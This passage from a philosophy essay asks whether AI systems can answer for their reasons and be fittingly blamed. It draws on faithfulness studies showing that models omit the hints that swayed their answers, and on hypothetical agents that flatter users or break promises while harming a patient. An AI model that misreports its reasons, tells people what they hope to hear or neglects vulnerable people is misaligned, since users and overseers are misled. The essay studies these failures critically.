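Even a sound version of Keshet's argument might not rule out attributability. Keshet takes responsibility to require the capacity to endorse, revise and answer for one's actions. Travis may lack that capacity where other people's lives are concerned, but he is still ruthless. The narrower claim that a machine's states are not about anything for the machine would count against attributing character traits to Tesber or to a dishonest chatbot. Tesber would then no more want profit than a thermometer believes it is 22°C. But thermometers do not give different readings depending on whether anyone can check them. A defender of Altehenger and colleagues could reasonably ask how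 much behaviour that varies in this way we can explain without supposing that the machine wants something.

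## Whether an AI system can answer for its reasons

A tenant's boiler is broken. She asks an AI assistant whether she can stop paying rent until the landlord repairs it, and mentions that her brother-in-law, who once worked for a solicitor, is sure she can. The assistant agrees with him, but the law where she lives doesn't allow it, and the landlord starts proceedings to evict her. She goes back to the assistant and asks why it told her that.

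The tenant might want a causal explanation of the assistant's advice. Perhaps its training text came mostly from places where tenants may withhold rent, or perhaps its developers had rewarded it for agreeing with people, so that the brother-in-law's opinion swayed the answer. An engineer could find this out without asking the assistant anything. If a solicitor had given her the same advice, she would instead want to know what he thought counted in favour of it. He might say that a landlord who neglects repairs has broken his side of the agreement, so she needn't keep hers. He may also have been tired that morning, which would help to explain the bad advice, but he couldn't offer his tiredness as a reason for it.

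The solicitor's reason may still be a bad one. Tollon distinguishes explanations, which describe what goes on inside a system, from justifications, which appeal to standards outside it, such as the law. To answer for his advice, the solicitor has to give the reason he acted on and let her judge it by such a standard. If he gives a sound argument that he thought of only afterwards, he may have justified the advice, but he hasn't told her why he gave it. Under Shoemaker's test, he must also be able to say why he gave this advice instead of telling her to keep paying.

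Present assistants are almost the opposite of the systems Tollon describes, which can give technical explanations but make no judgements. The tenant's assistant will readily discuss broken agreements and the duty to repair, but will have much more trouble describing the computation that produced its advice. So we need to ask whether the considerations it offers influenced that advice.

### Answers that satisfy people

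In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Daniel Tigard (2021) proposes a less demanding standard for machines. He defines technological answerability as the capacity to recognise human demands for answers and respond accordingly. He is concerned with what John Danaher calls the severance problem, in which automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens around them. In one of Tigard's examples, an elderly woman notices that her lights have dimmed and asks her robotic assistant why. It replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions start at 19:00. She does not need a full technical explanation, and the short answer restores some of her understanding of what is happening in her house.

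Tigard borrows Michael McKenna's idea that holding someone responsible is like a conversation. Someone acts, the person affected objects, and the first person answers with an excuse, a justification or an admission. The answer need not state the exact cause. If you ask a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "Sorry, I have a cold" is adequate, but "Because I need to breathe while eating" is not. Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that only humans can give reasons and that humans should therefore answer for what machines do. Tigard objects that this loses the direct exchange between the agent and the person affected. But he grants that machines don't act on human-like reasons, and he doesn't claim that we ought to hold them responsible. Technological answerability is therefore a useful design feature modelled on a kind of responsibility, and a machine could have it without being responsible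 for anything.

Tollon worries that companies could use satisfying answers to draw attention away from ethical problems in how they designed a system. Tigard's examples show how easily this could happen. When a music app recommends a band, he imagines it answering that the listener seemed to like similar music, or that the record label had paid to reach listeners like her. Both answers could be true, and a company might prefer to give only the first. The answer about the lights is also incomplete. It explains the dimming by the woman's sleep but leaves out that somebody decided her sleep mattered more than her evening reading.

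The tenant's assistant will probably apologise and say that it should have checked the local law. This is a perfectly good move in McKenna's conversation, but it suggests a lapse of attention. If the cause was training that rewarded agreement, the apology draws the tenant's attention away from the people who chose to train it that way. Tigard recommends keeping machines' answers discernibly different from human ones to guard against deception, but this wouldn't help her much, because she knows she is talking to a machine and is wrong only about why it misled her.

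### Whether the stated reason did any work

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reports what led to the output. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied a common test of faithfulness to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The models answered each of 498 multiple-choice questions without help, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it. When a model switched to the wrong answer, Young checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

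The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Models acknowledged the professor hint 53.9 per cent of the time. They acknowledged a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key more often (79.4 per cent) than a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5 per cent). The tenant's brother-in-law is most like the professor, so on these figures the assistant's reasoning might well not mention him.

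Users often see only the final reply, and most final replies did not mention the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, since the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply could leave out the hint simply because it was short.

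The rates also depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same reasoning texts raised Young's overall figure to 82.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 per cent, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints, found 39 per cent. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59 per cent for the same model and only 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models are also more faithful than others on ordinary questions without planted hints, but still not entirely faithful.

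Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked something more useful to the tenant, which is whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. An observer, itself another model, then predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

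(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some privileged access to itself. The explanation and the next answer may instead resemble each other because the same weights produce both, without either reporting on the other. For someone who only wants to predict the assistant's next answer, the explanation is about as useful in either case.

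Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so the principle alone did not determine its first choice.

Another way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it mentions. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates with short profiles and say what was missing from one they rejected. A model might say, for example, that a film's profile did not mention its director's death. Rastogi then added that fact to the profile and asked again. In one group of three models, adding the missing fact made a switch to that candidate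 more likely than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect did not clearly appear in a second group. In a version with more candidates, the same irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of one the model had not mentioned, so part of the effect came from where the sentence was. About 32 per cent of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact they said was missing.

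### Looking inside, and the comparison with people

These tests only compare one output with another. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a separate computation, which starts from the answer it has already given and may construct a plausible story from that alone. If the explanation leaves out the brother-in-law, the transcript can't show whether the model took him into account when it answered. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity.

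One method is concept injection, in which researchers add a pattern representing a known concept to the model's activations, then ask the model about its internal states to see whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer such questions accurately, and describes this as a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since a model could guess correctly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also requires grounding, which means that the report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did.

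Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences. After enough of this training, some models could report the preferences accurately without being trained to report anything. The internal parts that mattered for deciding and for reporting were more alike in these models than in models whose reports were wrong. This is the best evidence here that a model's account of its reasons can draw on what produced its decisions, though Atkinson and colleagues claim it only for their restricted setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, however, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It cites work by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked those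 of other models.

People also misreport the reasons for their choices. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. We don't conclude that those participants couldn't answer for their choices. If answerability required always reporting causes correctly, nobody would be answerable. Comparing the percentages above with an idealised human would also be unfair, because researchers designed many of the tests to draw out errors and didn't run them on people.

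GPT-5.2's change of principle looks worse than a human slip, but the model answered the two dilemmas separately, with no record of the first. Someone who had forgotten the first dilemma might do the same. Unlike the model, though, people usually have a past they can be reminded of. A man who says he chose a coat for its warmth may be wrong about why he chose it. But when a friend points out that the other coat is warmer, he has to give up the reason or change the coat, and next winter she may remind him of what he said. By giving the reason he has committed himself to it, even if he thought of it only after choosing. A model can also revise its answer when a user points out an inconsistency, so the difference depends on whether the model has committed itself to anything.

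### Commitments that nobody seems to hold

Ordinary speech creates commitments of this kind all the time. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday and it isn't, you owe her in particular an apology or an excuse, because she is the one you told. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that we cannot describe conversations with chatbots without words such as "stated" and "promised", and that these words bring commitments with them. Yet the chatbot doesn't seem able to hold a commitment, and often nobody else seems to hold it either. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case where we would normally hold someone responsible but nobody is a suitable candidate, and Löhr thinks chatbots produce a new kind.

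Many philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy through which a person or company speaks. Philip Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Löhr agrees about purchases. If you order chocolate through Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. He then imagines a future Alexa that learns from its user and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes at first. It says the sun is shining when it isn't, or promises to buy a product when it's released but doesn't. Amazon didn't control these utterances and may be unable to find out why the order was never placed. Löhr thinks Amazon isn't the proper target of a complaint if the device is working as advertised.

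That leaves what he calls a dilemma. We must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do. He prefers to extend the notion.

His case against holding the company responsible is weaker than it looks. Amazon can't foresee each sentence, but it chose to sell a product that states things confidently while it is still learning, and it can answer for that choice. The warning in the manual also changes what the user may expect, because if she knows the device is guessing, its remark about the sun commits anyone to less. The argument from vocabulary is also inconclusive. As a commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* remarks, we say a table has legs without expecting it to walk. The post observes that until recently anything that could give reasons could also be held responsible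 for them, so nobody had to ask whether something could do the first without the second.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes a position between the options, arguing that models communicate in the sense that people interpret their output and act on it. But only people decide whether a statement is correct, bear the consequences of relying on it, and give it standing by taking it up. Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of what each has committed to and is entitled to say. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the human keeps score. On this view, the assistant's statement about rent was wrong, but the assistant broke no commitment because it had made none.

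On this account, better introspection would not enable a model to answer for its reasons. A model might report its internal states with perfect accuracy and still not have put itself in a position where others can challenge it, penalise it and withdraw its entitlement to be believed. Fenoglio holds that a community confers this position, so no test of behaviour could show that a model has it, though its absence is easier to overlook in a more capable model.

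This describes the tenant's situation better than Löhr's dilemma does. She can treat "you may withhold rent" as a statement, check it and find it false without supposing that the assistant owed her the truth. But no evidence about a model could count against Fenoglio's definition of participation, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position he describes. So the asymmetry depends on our institutions and is less fixed than his word "structural" suggests. If an agency licensed AI legal assistants, kept a record of their errors and barred the worst from giving advice, an assistant could lose its entitlement to be believed. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr discusses, would still object that losing credibility isn't bad for a system with no interests of its own. That objection seems more durable, since licensing would not give the assistant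 anything to care about.

### What the tenant can reasonably do

It makes sense for her to ask the assistant for reasons. If she asks "Why did you say that?", she is requesting a report on what produced the advice, and the experiments give her only moderate grounds for believing the reply. She will get further by asking "What supports the view that I can withhold rent?", because she can check the reasons it gives against the law, and they are equally good or bad whether or not they influenced the assistant. If she wants to know whether mentioning her brother-in-law influenced the advice, she could ask the original question again in a new conversation without mentioning him. One repetition won't prove much because answers vary, but several might. None of this presupposes answerability in Shoemaker's sense. Coeckelbergh would say that the company should answer for why the assistant tends to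 agree with people, but she can ask the company and still question the assistant.

She can also criticise the advice for ignoring that tenancy law varies from place to place, just as we can fault an argument in an anonymous pamphlet. Disapproving of the assistant for judging badly presupposes more, because on Shoemaker's account it must have made a judgement in which it could weigh telling her to keep paying. The evidence that assistants can do this is mixed. Reasoning models often write out considerations on both sides, and some of what they write helps to predict what they do. But they also leave out influences that changed their answers and cite principles they drop in the next case. A person who did this as often would still be answerable, because we have other grounds for thinking that she weighs considerations and can stand by the result, whereas with the assistant we have mainly the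 text. "Poor judgement" is a fair description if it means that the assistant handles certain considerations badly, as a chess program might, but the disapproval that Shoemaker pairs with regret isn't yet warranted.

Withdrawing trust assumes the least about the assistant, since people can stop trusting even a barometer. If the assistant erred by agreeing with a view the tenant had reported, she should trust it less when she has revealed what she hopes to hear, but perhaps no less when she asks it to translate a letter. She might also feel betrayed, as she would by a friend who had told her what she wanted to hear. That feeling assumes that the assistant owed her some regard, and its ability to give reasons would not by itself show that it did.

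## Accountability without full resentment

The tenant who feels betrayed by her AI assistant is close to resenting it. On Shoemaker's theory, resentment belongs to accountability and fits only agents capable of empathy, so an assistant that feels nothing is not accountable. But resentment has several parts, and people can keep some of them after giving up others. Wallace's baseball players still judged the cheat to be at fault after they stopped penalising him. Whether it makes sense to keep part of resentment toward a machine depends on what its target must be like for each part to be appropriate.

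### The parts of resentment

Suppose a hospital clinic uses an AI agent to run its appointments and has told it to keep the doctors busy. One patient, an elderly man with a stammer, takes a long time on the phone, so the agent keeps postponing his appointment in favour of people it can deal with quickly. When his daughter complains, the agent apologises warmly and promises this won't happen again. The next week it postpones his appointment again, and by the time a doctor sees him he is much sicker.

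If a human receptionist did this, the daughter would judge that the receptionist had disregarded her father. She would protest and demand better treatment for him. She would want the receptionist to feel how bad it was for him, and she would want the clinic to discipline the receptionist. She might accept a real apology.

The judgement of disregard applies fairly well to the agent. It gave too little weight to the father's health, and the bookings are evidence of that whether or not it feels anything. The daughter would also think that the receptionist had slighted her father, but Levy's distinction between failing to respect people and showing them disrespect is a reason for caution about saying this of the agent. The agent slighted him only if its goals amount to caring about some things and not others.

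The daughter's demand raises Watson's question of whether the agent can understand it. The agent can restate the demand and explain why it is fair, which may satisfy Wallace, who asks only that the target know what response is called for. Macnamara would also want the agent to be capable of guilt. The broken promise is a more immediate reason to doubt that the agent understands. If its understanding of the complaint affects what it writes to the daughter but not how it fills the diary, her demand hasn't reached whatever is treating her father badly.

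Protest doesn't require the target to understand it, but it does require something to object to. A man who loses his house in a landslide may curse the hillside, but he has grounds for protest only if somebody should have built a wall. The father lost his appointments because of a priority that put him last, and the daughter can object to that priority. So protest is appropriate to about the same extent as the judgement of disregard.

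A wronged person's wish that the wrongdoer suffer for what it did is out of place if the wrongdoer feels nothing. Uncertainty about whether it can feel does little to justify the wish. If she thinks there is a small chance that it can suffer, she has a reason to treat it carefully, but hardly a reason to want it to suffer.

Readiness to sanction often combines a wish to protect others with a wish for the wrongdoer to lose something. Taking the bookings away from either the agent or the receptionist would protect other patients, but the receptionist would also lose something she valued.

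The daughter would judge the two apologies differently. If the receptionist apologised and then did the same thing again, her apology would look insincere, and the daughter would reasonably resent her more. If the agent repeats the mistake, it is more likely that its apologies have little influence on its bookings, perhaps because it kept no record of the complaint. The daughter can use its admission as information and check the diary to see whether it keeps its promise. But forgiving it would mean giving up resentment that she had reason to feel, and it is doubtful that she had any such reason, so she may just stop being angry instead.

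### Holding a machine to account by correcting it

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, defends a less demanding kind of accountability for machines. Medicine and war seem to require someone to be responsible when things go wrong, and he worries that relying on AI may leave no one responsible. He proposes that we can hold the machines themselves to account by restricting what they may do, correcting their behaviour and retraining them.

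He contrasts two views of responsibility. On the first, facts about a person make her responsible, and we should hold her responsible only if those facts are true of her. On the second, being responsible depends on our practice of holding people responsible. If the second view is right, we may not need to settle what goes on inside a machine before we hold it to account.

Restriction, correction and retraining would fit easily into Strawson's description of the objective attitude. If accountability for machines consists only of these measures, what Tigard calls accountability seems to be exemption.

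People sometimes hold an ordinary adult responsible by restricting what he may do. A medical regulator that suspends a careless surgeon protects patients and condemns what he did, whereas a manufacturer that recalls a faulty infusion pump protects patients without condemning the pump. We can tell these cases apart by imagining that the danger has passed. If the surgeon injures his hands and will never operate again, his former patients may still want the regulator to find against him. Once the manufacturer has scrapped the pumps, nobody wants a finding against them, although the patients may want one against the manufacturer. By this test, the booking agent is like the pump. If the clinic replaces it, the daughter may still want an inquiry and an apology from the clinic, but she would hardly want anything more done to the old software.

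Tigard could point out that parents also correct and restrict their children, and that this isn't merely management. But parents hope the child will see why she should behave differently, which is why Brandenburg could treat reproach as more than training. Retraining an AI system would be comparable only if the system changed because it understood the reason. Engineers may retrain the agent because it was unfair to the father, but then the engineers are the ones acting on the moral reason.

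In a companion article, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard replies to Champagne, who thought the facts-first view had been around too long to dislodge. Tigard thinks Strawson's influence shows otherwise, though he adds that the two views are extremes and that few philosophers hold either in a pure form. He concedes that AI systems are not similar enough to us in kind to be candidates for the sorts of responsibility we ascribe to one another. Moral responsibility, he says, is found primarily in the natural moral community, even if that community now contains artificial agents.

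The concession brings Tigard close to those who would exempt machines. Putting the practice first helps him less than it seems to, because the practice Strawson described already contains exemptions. People who get angry also ask whether they are dealing with a small child or a delirious patient, and they often stop being angry when they find out. Anyone who extends the practice to machines has to ask the same question about them. The measures Tigard recommends may be the right way to treat the booking agent, but they express the objective attitude toward it, and the accountability is between the daughter and the people who run the clinic.

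### What blame would still accomplish

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, list the valuable things that blame does among people, counting as blame anything from open anger to calmly unfriending someone. They argue that if blaming AI systems would still do enough of these things, we have a pro tanto reason to blame them, which other considerations might outweigh. The systems they have in mind represent the world, have goals and act on both, and they assume that many existing systems fit this description.

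Retribution is not a reason to blame present AI systems. Blame can give the guilty what they deserve only if it harms them, and harming something means causing it pain, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or making its life worse. Altehenger and Menges think present AI systems plausibly have no conscious experiences. They allow that such systems may have desires, but see no reason to think that blame generally frustrates them, and they find it unclear what a machine's interests or quality of life would be. They don't consider this much of a loss, because they also deny that harming the guilty is good in itself.

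Blame can also change behaviour, and they are optimistic that it could do so in machines. A system might pass complaints to a human supervisor, who alters its priorities if the complaints are justified, or it might learn from blame directly after training on a large set of examples. They claim that a machine that has learned the lesson won't act against its better judgement through weakness of will, and that a well-designed one won't respond by blaming someone else. The claim about weakness of will looks too hopeful, since the booking agent could state the lesson and then ignore it. And if blame works only as a training signal, any other signal with the same effect would do, so we have a reason to send the system corrective feedback but hardly a reason to resent it.

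The third function of blame is to start a moral conversation. When we blame a friend for a cruel joke, she can explain herself, learn how we see it and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges think current systems can't take part in such an exchange because the systems can't explain or justify what they did. They are not persuaded that chatbots have changed this. But people also discuss the crimes of slaveholders and Nazis, who are dead, to improve their own moral understanding. We could likewise discuss a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above pedestrians' safety, even if the car takes no part.

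They say much the same of protest. A pedestrian who objects to the car's priorities stands up for her own safety in front of other people, whether or not the car understands her. People can likewise protest against a dictator who will never learn of the protest. Such protest seems appropriate as long as she is right about the car's priorities.

Blame also signals commitment. Someone who angrily rebukes a colleague for a racist joke shows the victim and any bystanders that he rejects the racism, and because the reaction is nearly automatic, it is hard to fake. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Many diners would want to show the others that they reject this, and they could do so by speaking angrily to the robot.

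Finally, blame helps people to manage relationships. They use T. M. Scanlon's account, on which to blame someone is to recognise that he has damaged a relationship and to change one's attitudes accordingly. They imagine replacing Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, with an AI system whose users have trained it to put the staff plan first. If it starts to favour searching for bargains and the plans go wrong, the users will stop relying on it, much as an employer would give Stevens's duties to someone else. Scanlon himself applied the idea to a ferry company that loses its licence after a fatal accident. The comparison is fair, but it shows that this kind of blame is rather thin, since people can also stop relying on a barometer. The employer's response to Stevens is more than that because he believes Stevens could have taken the care expected of him and didn't.

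On their account, blaming a machine can still serve five of the six functions. Conversation, protest and signalling remain because they serve the person blaming and her audience, and the target need not take part. But if the machine need not take part, it may not need to be the target either. A diner can show solidarity by saying "That's a disgraceful way to treat him", which condemns the treatment and leaves open who is to blame for it. The pedestrian can protest against the car's priorities by writing to the company that sells it. These three functions therefore give us much more reason to respond publicly when a machine treats someone badly than to resent the machine.

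Altehenger and Menges do not claim that a useful response is therefore fitting. They call blame "fully appropriate" only if it is fitting, deserved and permissible, and they accept that blaming children can sometimes be permissible because it does good, without being fully appropriate. In this article they leave open whether AI systems can be blameworthy, though elsewhere, with Schulte, they answer that question for attributability blame. They argue here that even if no machine is blameworthy, the usual moral objection to blaming the innocent, that it is unfair or undeserved, does not apply to machines. They think this objection depends on blame hurting the person blamed.

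This seems right about fairness, but fittingness doesn't depend on who gets hurt. An employee who laughs at her manager's feeble joke may benefit without harming anyone, but the joke still isn't funny. Similarly, the daughter's resentment might encourage other patients to complain and still represent the agent as having slighted her father when it couldn't slight anyone. Her mistake could also affect what she does next, if she waits for the agent to show remorse or is satisfied when it seems to.

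Or she might not hold the clinic accountable. Altehenger and Menges take seriously the worry that blaming machines lets their makers off the hook. They reply that the reason to blame the machine may be outweighed, so that we should sometimes blame only the company, and that in some cases no human being is blameworthy. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* gives the reactive attitudes an important role in helping the victims in such cases make sense of what has happened to them. Altehenger and Menges add that victims sometimes need support on the spot, when the real culprit isn't there. These replies are reasonable as far as they go, but a company has an interest in customers directing their anger at its product, most of all when the company is at fault.

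### Views on which accountability needs more

Sparrow et al. (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most people who have considered the question think machines cannot be moral agents. Those who apply Strawson's ideas to machines disagree about what the machines lack.

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, tie moral responsibility to emotion. They follow Pamela Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, on which the capacities that matter are those that members of the moral community ordinarily have, including the capacities to feel reactive attitudes, recognise them as demands and respond to them. On this view, an AI system is responsible if the community is disposed to hold reactive attitudes toward it and it really has these capacities. People readily get angry with machines, so whether a system is responsible depends mainly on the second condition.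 Smith and Vickers call a system "weak" if it imitates human behaviour without any inner life or will, and "strong" if it behaves as we do and has an inner life or will. Weak systems are exempt, however convincingly they respond to rage, but some strong ones could be responsible.

They compare hitting your knee on a coffee table with being hit on the knee by a mugger. Both hurt, and being upset is natural in both cases, but the table has no will that could be good or ill. A weak AI system is like the table, because by definition nothing goes on inside it. They also consider whether weak systems could join the moral community by becoming common, since their account appeals to what is ordinary. They answer that if children aged three or younger made up 55 per cent of the world's population, we still wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder.

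The definition of weak AI makes Smith and Vickers' conclusion safe, but it leaves open which systems are weak. They reply that we can't look inside our neighbours either, and that we will have to judge machines partly by what we can observe, with a healthy scepticism. But we judge our neighbours by their having bodies and histories like ours, as well as by what they do. A language model learned to talk about feelings from people who had them, so its fluency on the subject is weaker evidence than a neighbour's would be.

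Their argument is also strong against the wish that the wrongdoer feel what she has done, but weaker against the bare judgement that a system gave someone's interests too little weight, since this judgement doesn't assume that the system could feel resentment or guilt. They themselves say that we respond to exempt beings with "muted attitudes", and we do much more than manage small children, whom they count as exempt.

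Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant think the important difference between people and machines is vulnerability. They think humans share machines' ignorance and lack of control, since people often don't know why they act and control themselves imperfectly. They worry that the relationship between people and machines is one-sided. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, a description of a doctoral project they supervise, presents the gap as a critical imbalance between these technologies and the people they affect. When the daughter confronts the receptionist, each can hurt the other. The receptionist may brush the daughter off, but the receptionist may also feel ashamed, lose her colleagues' respect or lie awake over it. The agent can greatly harm the father, but nothing he or his daughter says can harm the agent.

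If accountability requires each party to be vulnerable to the other, it must require only that each is the kind of being who could suffer from what others think of them or do to them. A dictator surrounded by guards is practically invulnerable to his subjects, yet they may still fittingly resent him. Read this way, the requirement explains why confronting a machine can seem hollow even when the machine gives all the right answers.

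A third view reserves accountability for human beings because penalties don't reliably deter machines. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) write about government offices, which keep their staff in line partly through people's lasting aversion to losing rank, liberty or money. Engineers can easily build an AI system that responds to incentives, but they, an operator or a hostile hacker can just as easily stop it from responding, for instance by deleting whatever in its memory would make it avoid a penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore base their argument on how easily the aversion can be removed, and set aside consciousness and pain, which they think nobody can measure reliably.

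Schmitz and Bryson object to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's proposal to censure artificial agents by modifying them, cutting them off from networks or deleting them. They consider these security measures, and see no more point in calling them responsibility than in saying that we hold flies responsible by swatting them. They also warn of "ethics sinks", structures in which responsibility disappears because people have mistakenly assigned it to something that cannot bear it. The clinic's managers would create an ethics sink if they announced that they had disciplined the booking agent.

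This is a strong argument about institutions, but it proves less about resentment, because people don't become exempt by ceasing to care about penalties. A fanatic who welcomes prison is as fitting a target of resentment as one who dreads it. His immunity to penalties removes deterrence as a reason for sanctions, but his victim's complaint never depended on whether he could be deterred.

The example of psychopaths helps distinguish these requirements. Smith and Vickers say that we may be angry at a psychopath and punish him, but that we take the objective stance toward what he did once we know what he is. He lacks the empathy needed to respond to the kind of anger Shoemaker describes. But blame can still affect him, since he may hate to lose money, status or his freedom, and exposure may humiliate him even if it doesn't make him sorry. Many parts of resentment can therefore still apply to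 him, including the readiness to sanction and, for those who believe in it, retribution.

An AI system may be nearly the reverse of the psychopath. It may describe the victim's point of view better than the psychopath does, but it is doubtful that anything we do to it makes things worse for it. If the booking agent really wants a full diary, taking its permissions away frustrates a desire, which is one of the four kinds of harm on Altehenger and Menges's list. They say only that blame doesn't generally frustrate desires, and sanctions could. So if machines have desires and frustrating a desire is enough for harm, retribution against machines is possible. This seems a reason to doubt that it is enough. If a clinic gave the agent a different goal overnight, the frustration would end completely, but it is hard to believe that the clinic would have done the agent a kindness.

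The difference also affects how much care we owe each of them. Undeserved treatment can wrong a psychopath, which is one reason to exempt him from punishment when we are in doubt. If a machine has no interests, shouting at it doesn't wrong it. But then punishing it gives its victims nothing beyond the protection they would get from repairing it.

### Unequal regard in a decision rule

Most of these views depend on something behind the machine's conduct, such as a feeling or a stake in the outcome. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, instead look for regard in the decisions themselves. Starting from Strawson's demand for goodwill, they argue that fairness depends on how much concern a decision-maker has for people from different groups, not on the outcomes it produces for them. This concern shows in its decision thresholds, which depend on how bad it takes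 different errors to be.

We can work through a simple case. Suppose the clinic's software estimates the probability *p* that a patient won't turn up, and books a second patient into the same slot if the probability is high enough. It can make two errors. If it double-books someone who does come, he has to wait, and we can call the badness of this *w*. If it doesn't double-book someone who stays away, the doctor sits idle, and we can call the badness of that *s*. Double-booking is the better choice when the expected cost of an idle slot exceeds the expected cost of a wait:

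*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *w*, or equivalently *p* > *w* ÷ (*w* + *s*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the software double-books patients from one poor district once their estimate passes 25 per cent, the formula implies that *w* is a third of *s*. An idle slot is equally bad for the clinic whoever left it empty, so the software is treating a wait as a third as bad when the person waiting comes from that district. If it used the same threshold for everyone, patients from the district might still wait more often because more of them miss appointments. On Babic and Johnson King's account, that difference would not by itself show unequal concern.

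If resentment responds to a lack of regard, and a threshold can reveal lower regard, then resentment seems to fit the algorithm whether or not it feels anything. This is the strongest challenge to fully exempting the algorithm from accountability, because the judgement of disregard is exact enough for patients to check. But an unequal threshold isn't always a sign of contempt. If a delay is more dangerous for diabetic patients, the software ought to use a different threshold for them. We can infer that one group counts for less only if we know that the errors are equally bad for each group.

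It matters whose concern the numbers represent. Babic and Johnson King use the term "utility function" for a numerical measure of how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. If a manager set the 25 per cent threshold, the low concern is the manager's, and the software only carries it out. Resenting the software would then be like resenting a sheet of paper with the rule written on it, which would be an obvious mistake. The case is harder if nobody chose the number and the software arrived at it by learning to keep doctors busy. Then no person believed that these patients matter less, although someone may have failed to check.

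On a functionalist theory of desire, the software itself may hold this lesser concern. But the formula shows only that the software behaves as if waiting mattered less for these people. A thermostat set lower in the spare room also behaves as if guests mattered less than the family. Whether "concern" is more than a convenient word for a ratio depends on the earlier dispute about caring, which the mathematics doesn't settle. The formula is enough to show that patients from the district have a legitimate complaint, which they can state precisely and take to someone able to change the number. Their indignation is a fitting response to the arrangement and to the people who maintain it after learning what it does.

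### Praise and gratitude

The positive attitudes divide in a similar way. Suppose another clinic's agent notices that a patient keeps missing morning appointments, works out that her village has no early bus, and offers her an afternoon appointment. She can be glad of this. She can also praise the agent for handling the problem well, as people praise a chess program's sacrifice, because this kind of praise is about the quality of the performance.

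Gratitude requires more, because it responds to goodwill. Smith and Vickers hold that praising a weak AI system for goodwill is as misplaced as blaming it for ill will. We may be pleased with what it does and find that it makes life more enjoyable. The question of whether the agent meant the afternoon appointment to help the patient or only to fill the slot raises the same doubts as the question of whether the first agent slighted the old man. It would be inconsistent to credit machines with kindness despite these doubts but not with malice.

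Saying "thank you" to a machine is often just a polite habit, but misplaced gratitude can do harm because gratitude moves people to give something in return. A patient who feels indebted to the agent may be slower to complain when it makes a mistake, or may keep paying for a service because leaving seems ungrateful, and the company would then benefit from a debt she doesn't owe. She may well owe thanks to a person, perhaps the nurse who asked for the bus timetable to be included, and she is less likely to find out about him if she has already thanked the agent.

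## Excuses for particular acts, and the plea that the makers shaped the system

When an AI system does harm, the people who run it often say that it had the wrong information or only followed instructions. These would be ordinary excuses for a person. But excusing an agent assumes that it might have been to blame, so it is odd to excuse a machine that nobody could blame.

### What an excuse takes for granted

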